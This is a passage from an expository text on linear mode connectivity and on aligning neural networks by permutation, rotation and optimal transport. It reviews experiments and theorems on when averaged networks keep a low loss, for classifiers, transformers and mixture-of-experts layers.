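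Sharma and colleagues also report that weight matching relies on large weights, which appear late in training. In their main experiment, it failed on checkpoints from before about epoch 80. It also failed on heavily pruned networks, even though the permutation from the unpruned networks worked for them. For wide networks at the end of training, weight matching does as well as activation matching. Ainsworth and colleagues call its performance surprisingly competitive, given that it uses no data.

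### Learning the permutation from the loss

The straight-through method optimizes the loss of the average network directly. A permutation can't change by small steps, so the method keeps a second set of weights, θ̃, that can:

1. Start with θ̃ equal to A's weights.
2. Use weight matching to find the reordering of B closest to θ̃.
3. Average A with this reordered B, and compute the average network's loss on a batch of training data.
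4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the reordered weights, and use it to update θ̃, as if step 2 had not taken place.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The first pass gives the weight-matching solution, and later passes can improve on it. In experiments by Ainsworth and colleagues, this method gave the best results, but only by a fairly small margin over methods that need much less compute. The gradient is approximate because step 4 leaves out the jump in step 2, and the weight matching inside the loop can still stop too early.

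### Optimal transport

Sidak Pal Singh and Martin Jaggi proposed a softer kind of matching in 2020, which also works for layers of different widths. It gives the neurons in each layer equal masses that add up to 1, then uses optimal transport to move one layer's mass onto the other's while minimizing the total of mass times distance, where similar neurons are close together. If both layers have the same width, some one-to-one assignment of neurons is always optimal, and the method reduces to the assignment problem. If the widths differ, it has to split the mass of some neurons among several neurons in the other layer.

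Splitting a neuron's mass between several neurons can change the function. Suppose A computes |x| as [x]₊ + [−x]₊, and B computes it with three neurons as ½[x]₊ + ½[x]₊ + [−x]₊. Each neuron has mass ½ in A and ⅓ in B, so two thirds of B's mass is on copies of [x]₊. One sixth must therefore move to A's [−x]₊ neuron, and the incoming weight of the aligned neuron becomes −⅓ instead of −1. Reordering B's neurons would never alter their weights in this way. According to Sharma and colleagues, the earlier transport methods also went through the layers only once, in order, so when they compared weights they could not revise an early layer's matching based on a later layer.

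### Aligning many networks

Matching each pair separately can lead to the contradiction seen in the three networks at 0°, 60° and 120°. Cycle-consistent matching avoids it by giving each network i one permutation P_i into a common order. The match from network j to network i is then P_iᵀP_j, and any chain of matches that returns to its starting network is the identity. The natural objective is the sum of the weight-matching scores over all pairs, or 28 pairs for eight networks. Requiring consistency can make some pairs match less well than they would separately. In the example, at least one pair of networks has to match neurons 120° apart.

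Ainsworth and colleagues extend their algorithm to several networks with MergeMany, which in each round matches one network to the mean of all the others. A better match to that mean also raises the sum of the scores over all pairs, so the procedure works toward the cycle-consistent objective. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that the mean of unaligned networks need not have a low loss. Weight matching never evaluates the loss, so a high-loss mean does not harm it directly, but averaging unrelated neurons blurs the weights that it compares. The paper's method merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. Eight networks need four merges, then two, then one. This takes more computation, and an early mistake stays in the merged weights.

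### Keeping the neurons apart

All these methods put similar neurons in the same place, but in wide networks the two networks' active neurons can instead be put in different places. Suppose A and B each have four neurons and compute |x|, but A uses only neurons 1 and 2 and B uses only neurons 3 and 4, with all other weights zero. Averaging the weights halves each active neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, so each network contributes ¼|x| and the output is ½|x|. A classifier with halved scores still predicts the same classes, and multiplying its scores by a constant, known as temperature calibration, restores the loss. Adding the weights instead of averaging them gives the sum of the two functions.

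Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks can be averaged without matching their neurons. At 16 to 32 times the usual width, the average of independently trained networks was nearly as accurate as the originals, and calibration removed most of the loss barrier. The effect depends on low-rank weight matrices, and it disappeared when weaker weight decay let the rank grow. This complicates the usual explanation for why matching requires wide networks, which is that they offer more permutations to choose from.

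Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, search for permutations that keep the two networks apart at smaller widths. For each hidden layer, they minimize

‖W_(l+1)^A P_l a_l^B‖² + ‖W_(l+1)^B P_lᵀ a_l^A‖²,

averaged over inputs, where a_l^A and a_l^B are the two networks' activations. The sum is zero when neither network's next layer reads anything from the other's activations. Each layer is again a separate problem, but the expression is quadratic in P_l, so the assignment algorithm doesn't solve it. They first search over the same relaxed matrices that the stitching experiments used in place of permutations, and then round the result to a permutation.

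This helps most when the two networks learned different things. The method merged a handwritten-digit classifier with a clothing classifier, and it also merged two classifiers trained on different halves of the CIFAR-10 classes. Weight matching works poorly in both cases, presumably because many neurons have no good counterpart in the other network. The method depends on calibration, though, and its search can still miss the best permutation.

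### Why a failed search does not refute the conjecture

Finding a good reordering proves the conjecture that one exists for that pair of networks, but a failed search doesn't disprove it, because the search may have missed one. Checking every ordering is infeasible, since Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ of them for a ResNet-50. Even with one hidden layer, Entezari and colleagues put the limit for exhaustive search at 16 neurons, which have about 2·10¹³ orderings. Networks small enough to search completely are too narrow for the conjecture to cover.

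Entezari and colleagues randomly reordered the neurons of a trained network, so a perfect match between the original and the copy was guaranteed to exist. They then searched for a match with simulated annealing, which tries random reorderings and favors those that lower the error of the average network. For deep convolutional and residual networks, the search failed to reduce the barrier even between these copies. Its failure on independently trained networks of the same kind therefore does not show whether a good reordering exists for them.

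They used the same comparison as indirect evidence for the conjecture. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers between independent runs closely resembled the barriers between random reorderings of a single run, both before and after the search. The resemblance before the search is weak evidence, because averaging mismatched neurons ruins a network whether or not a good match exists. It is stronger evidence after a successful search, but those results come mostly from shallow networks on easy datasets.

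Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. When their methods left a barrier between narrow networks, they could not tell whether the search had missed a good permutation or the networks differed in more than the order of their neurons.

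## How far alignment works in practice

Matching the neurons of two independently trained networks removes nearly all of the loss barrier between them for some pairs and much less for others. How much it removes depends on the networks' width, depth and training recipe, as well as on the matching method.

### Width and depth in the first experiments

Entezari and colleagues first measured barriers without matching. In fully connected networks, the barrier rose with width until roughly the point where the network could just fit its training data, then fell. Adding layers raised it quickly, and convolutional and residual networks of ordinary depth had large barriers.

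Ainsworth and colleagues then used the matching algorithms of the previous section to remove the barrier between independently trained residual networks, but only when the networks were very wide. According to a 2025 study of width by Ito and colleagues, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 needed 32 times its usual width, and a VGG-16, a plain convolutional network, needed 4 times. Widening every layer 32-fold multiplies the number of weights by about 1,000, which takes ResNet-20 from about 270,000 parameters to more than 250 million, for a training set of 50,000 images. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, extra width made the averaged network more accurate, but a barrier remained.

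Ainsworth and colleagues also found that matching works poorly on untrained fully connected networks and better as training goes on. Their counterexample from the previous section is a pair of hand-built networks for the same two-dimensional classification task. SGD would not normally reach these networks, and they have so few hidden neurons that one can check every ordering.

### Collapsed activations

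Part of the barrier that remains after matching has a simple cause, which Keller Jordan and colleagues, Entezari among them, identified in *REPAIR* (2022). Matched neurons are similar but not identical, and averaging two imperfectly correlated signals produces a weaker signal. Suppose two matched neurons receive inputs to their activation functions that each have variance 1 over the data, with correlation ρ. The average of the two inputs has variance

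(1 + ρ)/2,

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0.75 for ρ = 0.5.

The loss of variance compounds with depth. If every layer of a plain 20-layer network multiplies the variance by 0.75, the standard deviation at the end is about 6% of what it should be, while the averaged biases keep their full size. A deep neuron's input therefore barely changes from one image to the next, and the network gives almost the same output for every image. Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse.

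Their correction restores each neuron's statistics:

1. Run some training inputs through both networks and through their average, and record the mean and standard deviation of every neuron's input to its activation function.
2. Set the target mean to the average of the two networks' means, and the target standard deviation to the average of their standard deviations.
3. Shift and scale each neuron's input in the averaged network until it has the target statistics.

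The shift and scale can go into the neuron's incoming weights and bias, so the repaired network has the same architecture as the originals. In networks with batch normalization, only the statistics stored in the normalization layers need to be remeasured. Applying the correction after matching reduced the barrier by 60–100% across many architectures, including 90% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 74% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

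These results support a slightly different claim from the original conjecture. In a network without normalization layers, repair gives every neuron a new scale and bias, so the repaired network no longer lies on the straight line between the two trained ones. A low loss after repair shows that the average contains most of what the trained networks learned, but networks on the line may still have high loss.

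### Very wide networks that need no matching

Ito and colleagues could average very wide networks without matching their neurons. The table gives the accuracy barrier at the midpoint, in percentage points, averaged over three merges. Width is relative to a standard network.

| Network and dataset | Width | No matching | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | ×16 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
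| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | ×16 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | ×16 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ×32 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Matching helped only on MNIST. Results vary widely between merges (the 4.9 has a standard deviation of 4.4), so the table does not prove that matching does harm, but matching is clearly unnecessary at these widths. Randomly reordering one network's neurons also left the average accurate.

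The formal version of the conjecture fails at ordinary widths because independent runs do not connect without matching. In these very wide networks, they nearly connect without it, so the formal version might hold with every network left as it is, provided that the loss is measured after temperature calibration.

To see why averaging can work in two opposite situations, consider one layer. Let the two networks have weights W_A and W_B, and let z_A and z_B be the activations that enter the layer. If the earlier layers of the averaged network produce the average activations, then this layer computes

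½(W_A + W_B) · ½(z_A + z_B) = ½(W_A z_A + W_B z_B) − ¼(W_A − W_B)(z_A − z_B).

The first term on the right is the average of what the two networks compute, and the second is an error. Good matching makes the weights and activations similar, so the error is small. Without matching, the error can be large, but the cross terms W_A z_B and W_B z_A can vanish instead. The left side is then ¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B), which is half the average, so each network's computation is preserved at a reduced scale. Both cases also require ReLU to act almost additively on the two networks' signals.

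The two situations cannot both hold, because if the weights are nearly equal, W_A z_B is close to W_A z_A, which is not zero. The very wide networks therefore connect because they differ enough not to interfere, and matched networks because they are similar.

The halving is also why calibration is needed. At the midpoint, a fully connected network with four weight layers and no biases produces one eighth of the average of the original scores. Ito and colleagues used 20% of the test images to fit a multiplier that restores the scale, then measured the loss on the rest. In VGG-11 and ResNet-20, batch normalization restores the scale inside the network.

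They traced the lack of interference to how few neurons a very wide network uses. In the second hidden layer, most neurons had inputs close to zero on all the data. If each of two networks uses a random 5% of a layer, only about 5% of one network's active neurons will share positions with active neurons of the other. Weight matching removes this separation by pairing active neurons with each other, which probably explains the larger barriers in the last column of the table.

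This is also why the effect needs strong weight decay. With a decay coefficient of 0.0001 instead of 0.003, the VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks interfered with each other, so training must also concentrate the computation in a few neurons.

Ito and colleagues also tested whether very wide networks lie in regions so flat that any movement is harmless. They moved a trained network in a random direction, by the distance that separates two trained networks. Once networks reached a modest width, this hardly affected accuracy, even though the midpoint between two trained networks still performed poorly at that width. Flatness in random directions is therefore a poor guide to flatness in the direction of another trained network.

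### Keeping networks apart at ordinary widths

If interference is the obstacle, averaging should work at smaller widths after a reordering that reduces interference than with no reordering. In 2026 Ito and colleagues tested this with the reciprocal-orthogonality search from the previous section, which positions the two networks' active neurons so that neither network's next layer responds to the other's. The table gives the averaged network's test accuracy in percent, over three pairs of networks. "Separated" means reordered by this search, using activations.

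| Network and dataset | Original networks | No matching | Weight matching | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 512 neurons per layer, MNIST | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 97.1 |
| Fully connected, 512 neurons per layer, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9 | 72.5 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| VGG-11 ×1, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20 ×16, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11 ×2, CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 64.6 |
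| ResNet-20 ×32, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 73.2 |

Separation recovered nearly all of the original accuracy even for a VGG-11 of standard width, where weight matching lost 6 points. The averaged VGG-11 had a calibrated loss of 0.38 after separation and 0.59 after weight matching, compared with 0.39 for the original networks. A version of the search that uses only the weights did about as well, except on ResNet-20, where it lost 2 to 3 points more.

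Calibrated loss also stayed low beyond the line between the two networks, throughout the triangle whose corners are the first network, the reordered second network, and the sum of their weights.

All of these networks are small image classifiers, so the experiments do not show whether separation works for language models, which may use a larger share of their neurons.

### Networks built without symmetries

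If neuron reordering causes the loss barrier between trained networks, then networks whose neurons cannot be reordered without changing the function should connect without alignment. Lim and colleagues tested this in 2024 by building such networks in two ways. One freezes a different random subset of each neuron's incoming weights at random values, and the other uses an activation function that mixes the neurons through a fixed random matrix. They observed linear mode connectivity between independently trained networks of this kind without any alignment.

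Bürgin and colleagues varied the size of the frozen weights to test whether the barrier disappears because the reordering symmetry is gone. Freezing weights at zero removes the exact symmetry just as freezing them at large random values does, so both should remove the barrier if that explanation is right. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over eight pairs of each kind.

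Bürgin and colleagues matched networks whose frozen weights make an exact reordering of the neurons impossible. To do so, they treated all the weights, frozen and trained, as those of an ordinary network. With weights frozen at zero, the barrier was as high as in ordinary networks, and matching the neurons reduced it about as much. With large frozen values, even without matching, the barrier disappeared in the fully connected networks and shrank in the ResNets.

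They also compared the activation-matching score of the neurons' existing order with that of the best reordering. As the frozen values grew, the two scores converged, while random orderings continued to score much lower. When the two scores are close, neurons in the same position do roughly the same job in different runs, so neuron 37 of one run corresponds to neuron 37 of another.

The explanation is how much extra weight the network needs to swap two neurons' jobs. Weights frozen at zero increase this amount only slightly, because a neuron can often use correlated inputs instead. Large frozen values increase it much more, because a neuron must also cancel the starting tendency they give it.

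The effect is weaker when the data vary in few independent directions, because many neurons then have similar tendencies. For m neurons and data that vary in k dimensions, Bürgin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the smallest difference between any two neurons' frozen parts that scales like √k · m^(−2/k). With 64 neurons, this expression is 0.02 for k = 2, 1.0 for k = 8 and 4.4 for k = 32. In networks trained on synthetic data with these three dimensions, averaging without matching lowered accuracy by 46.4, 15.7 and 6.1 percentage points, respectively. These results agree with the bound only in their ordering, and each accuracy figure comes from two pairs of networks.

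Fixing some weights at zero can determine the neurons' roles in the special case where few neurons can read each signal. In another synthetic task, the target depended on two signals, each of which appeared in one or more of 20 inputs, and each neuron could train only 15% of its incoming weights. Only 15% of the neurons can read a signal that appears in one input, but about 80% can read one that appears in ten. The barrier without matching was low in the first case and high in the second, as expected from these fractions.

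Fixing neurons' roles can limit what a network learns. When the frozen part dominates, a neuron cannot move far from its random starting function, so the network learns fewer features. Bürgin and colleagues prove that two-layer ReLU networks in this regime cannot approximate certain targets well. An architecture that makes networks easy to average can therefore be worse for learning.

### Transformers need rotations as well

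Reordering alone is not enough to match two transformers, because the residual stream also allows rotations. Two training runs may therefore encode the same information in the stream along different directions. De Varda and colleagues found that an optimized rotation matched two models' streams much better than the original axes did, which suggests that this happens in practice.

Early attempts to align transformers mostly extended neuron matching. *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues, 2024) showed that soft matches, which split a neuron among several others, worked better for transformers than one-to-one matches. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (Verma and Elbayad, 2024) reordered the units of separately trained BERT models, which are transformers that process text. This reduced the loss barriers between the models compared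 with plain averaging, but did not eliminate them.

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), Theus, Cabodi and colleagues also used orthogonal and general invertible maps. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, describe the procedure:

1. Merge the learned scales of each LayerNorm into the neighboring weights, subtract the mean from everything written to the residual stream, and replace LayerNorm by RMSNorm.
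2. Describe each attention head by its two products, one for queries and keys and one for values and output. The invertible matrices inside the head cancel from these products, so they need no matching.
3. Reorder the heads and the MLP neurons by solving assignment problems.
4. Rotate the residual stream of one model toward that of the other with a learned orthogonal matrix.

The first step turns a LayerNorm model into one with full rotational symmetry, as derived earlier. Steps 3 and 4 learn their maps from the loss, using the same straight-through trick as for permutations.

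A general invertible map would fit one model's stream to the other's at least as well as a rotation, but it would not commute with RMSNorm, so it would change what the transformed model computes even before averaging. Step 2 accounts for the general invertible maps inside a head, but interpolating the products may give a head that does not fit into one of the original size, because the average of two products of rank 64 can have rank 128.

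Theus and colleagues reported straight paths with low or zero barriers for vision transformers and GPT-2 models. With this kind of alignment, Zhang and colleagues measured barriers much smaller than one would expect from unrelated weights but far from zero. They trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters on roughly a billion tokens, using five random seeds. The table gives the validation-loss barrier for pairs trained with the same optimizer. The bent path consists of two straight pieces that meet at a third model, which Zhang and colleagues trained to keep the loss low.

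| Dataset | AdamW, straight | AdamW, bent | Muon, straight | Muon, bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| BookCorpus | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| One Billion Word | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

An excess loss of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, about a third less probability than it would without the excess, which is a large drop in quality for a language model. The low figures for the bent paths are not evidence of linear mode connectivity, because a bent path can go around a barrier, as the curved paths between image classifiers did in 2018.

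### The effect of the optimizer

The straight barriers in the table hardly depend on whether the pair was trained with AdamW or Muon, except on enwik8, but the two optimizers produce different weight matrices. A matrix trained with AdamW stretches a few directions far more than the rest, while one trained with Muon stretches all directions more evenly. Zhang and colleagues measured this by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one. The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions. In one MLP matrix, the stable rank was 61 with AdamW and 140 with Muon.

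A bent path also connected these two models. Along it, the validation loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 while the stable rank rose steadily from one model's value to the other's. Stable rank stayed roughly constant along paths between two models trained with the same optimizer. Zhang and colleagues infer that each optimizer has its own region of good solutions and that low-loss paths can connect these regions.

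Earlier theory indicates that if AdamW with weight decay λ converges, no weight exceeds 1/λ in size, and that Muon similarly bounds how far a matrix can stretch any vector. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a wide enough two-layer ReLU network, the solutions that fit the training data exactly and satisfy one optimizer's bound form a single connected set. At width two, they construct a dataset where the AdamW and Muon solutions lie in separate pieces, and every path between the pieces reaches a squared-error loss of at least ½.

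### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with several, called experts. A gate scores the experts for each input, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted sum. A sparse layer uses only the top few experts. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, work out the gate's symmetries. The layer's output doesn't change if one reorders the experts together with their scores, or adds the same linear function of the input to every score. They prove that the gate has no other symmetries under certain conditions. For a dense gate, which uses all the experts, the conditions are that the experts compute different functions and that the differences between their gate vectors are all distinct. The theorems exclude layers that use only the top-scoring expert, where multiplying all the scores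 by a positive number also leaves the output unchanged.

Only the reordering affects averaging. If one network's scores all have an extra term, then every network on the line has a fraction of that term in all of its scores, and softmax ignores the fraction too. Matching therefore has two stages:

1. **Match the experts.** Compare either their gate weights, after subtracting the average over the experts, or their internal weights. For the second option, Tran and colleagues compare products such as AᵀA, where A holds an expert's incoming weights, because these don't depend on the order of its neurons.
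2. **Match the neurons** inside each pair of matched experts by ordinary weight matching.

Four experts have only 24 possible orderings, few enough to compare the first stage's choice with all of them. In 12-layer vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ordering it chose ranked about second to fifth on average. The barrier for that ordering was higher than the barrier for the best one by at most 3.4% of the gap between the best ordering's barrier and the barrier without matching. With a poor expert order, the barrier stayed close to its level without matching, even after neuron matching.

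The barriers stayed low for dense, sparse and shared-expert layers and for image and language models. But this test was easier than merging two independently trained models. In the main experiments, Tran and colleagues took one pretrained transformer, replaced the MLP in a single layer with new experts, and trained only those experts with different seeds. The two models shared every other layer, including those that fix the coordinates of the residual stream. The results show that expert layers can be aligned within a shared network, but not whether two mixture-of-experts models trained entirely from scratch would connect.

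### What theorems guarantee for wide networks

*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* has the result closest to the original conjecture. It proves that two sufficiently wide two-layer networks trained with SGD are, with high probability, linearly connected after their neurons are reordered. For deeper networks, it gives bounds on the necessary width but assumes that the weight vectors of neurons within a layer are independent. Training violates this assumption because each neuron's updates depend on what the other neurons compute.

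The idea behind the proof also explains why alignment improves so slowly with width. If the neurons of both networks are random draws from the same distribution of weight vectors, wider layers contain closer matches. In a d-dimensional space, the typical distance between matched points shrinks like n^(−1/d) for n neurons. Halving this distance takes 2ᵈ times as many neurons, or 8 times for d = 3 and about 1,000 times for d = 10. Weight vectors that occupy only a few dimensions therefore match closely at much smaller widths. This fits the observation that strong weight decay, which produces low-rank weights, makes averaging easier.

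The connectedness result of Zhang and colleagues requires even more neurons. For Muon, their proof needs four times as many neurons as there are on/off patterns a ReLU neuron can have over the training set. For 1,000 examples in general position in 10 dimensions, this is about 2·10²² neurons. The result also guarantees only a curved path.

Bürgin and colleagues prove a bound that holds at any width for a single ReLU layer with normally distributed inputs. If each neuron's trained part is at most β times the size of its frozen part, the activations of the averaged layer differ from the average activations by at most on the order of β^(3/2). The difference is small because a neuron whose frozen part dominates switches on and off at nearly the same inputs in both networks, and ReLU is linear on either side of the switch. Extending the bound to deep networks would require similar control in every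 layer.

### Symmetry, width or fixed roles

The experiments rule out symmetry alone as the explanation for the loss barrier between two training runs. Freezing some weights at zero removed the exact symmetry, but the barrier remained. Strong weight decay in very wide networks removed the barrier, even though their neurons could still be reordered without changing the function. Two runs can give the same role to different neurons without being exact reorderings of each other.

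Width alone isn't enough either, because very wide networks trained with weak weight decay had large loss barriers. Width seems to help indirectly, by giving a matching algorithm closer matches to choose from and by leaving enough unused neurons for two networks to be aligned so that their active neurons don't overlap.

How firmly training fixes each neuron's role explains more of the evidence, including Lim and colleagues' networks and the copies that split off late from a shared training run. But in the very wide networks, even random reorderings connect, so neurons there cannot have fixed roles. The layer equation covers all the cases better than any single cause. Averaging works when two networks' computations agree closely or barely interact, and symmetry, width and training recipe matter because they affect these two conditions. The equation does not predict which condition a given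 training run will satisfy.

### What a low barrier leaves open

Two networks can have a low barrier between them without having the same neurons. The barrier between the very wide networks is low although their active neurons are in different positions and their weights hardly overlap. Even after matching, neurons may correspond only roughly, because the stitching experiments found differences between trained networks that reordering and rescaling could not remove.

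A successful merge does not show that the two networks compute the same function. The separation method even merged classifiers trained on different halves of the CIFAR-10 classes, which reused the same five output labels, into a network that runs both functions side by side. For ResNet-20, the network with the summed weights reached 83.3% accuracy on all the test images, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble that averaged the two networks' scores.

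The barrier also depends on the data used to measure the loss. On paths from AdamW-trained to Muon-trained models, Zhang and colleagues found a small barrier on the training distribution and a negative one on other text, where the intermediate models had a lower loss than the interpolated loss of the endpoints. So models that look interchangeable on the training distribution can still differ on other data.

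Two models can have no loss barrier between them and still compute different functions. For example, a linear model f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might be trained on examples where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the target is their common value. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit perfectly, as does every point on the line between them, so the barrier is exactly zero. But on the new input (1, −1), the first model outputs 1, the second outputs −1, and the model with their average weights outputs 0. The first model uses only x₁ and the second uses only x₂, so they also compute their outputs differently.

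*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues, 2023) argues that two models that are not linearly connected rely on different mechanisms for their predictions. Models that are linearly connected can also rely on different mechanisms, since the two solutions of the linear model are perfectly connected and share no mechanism.
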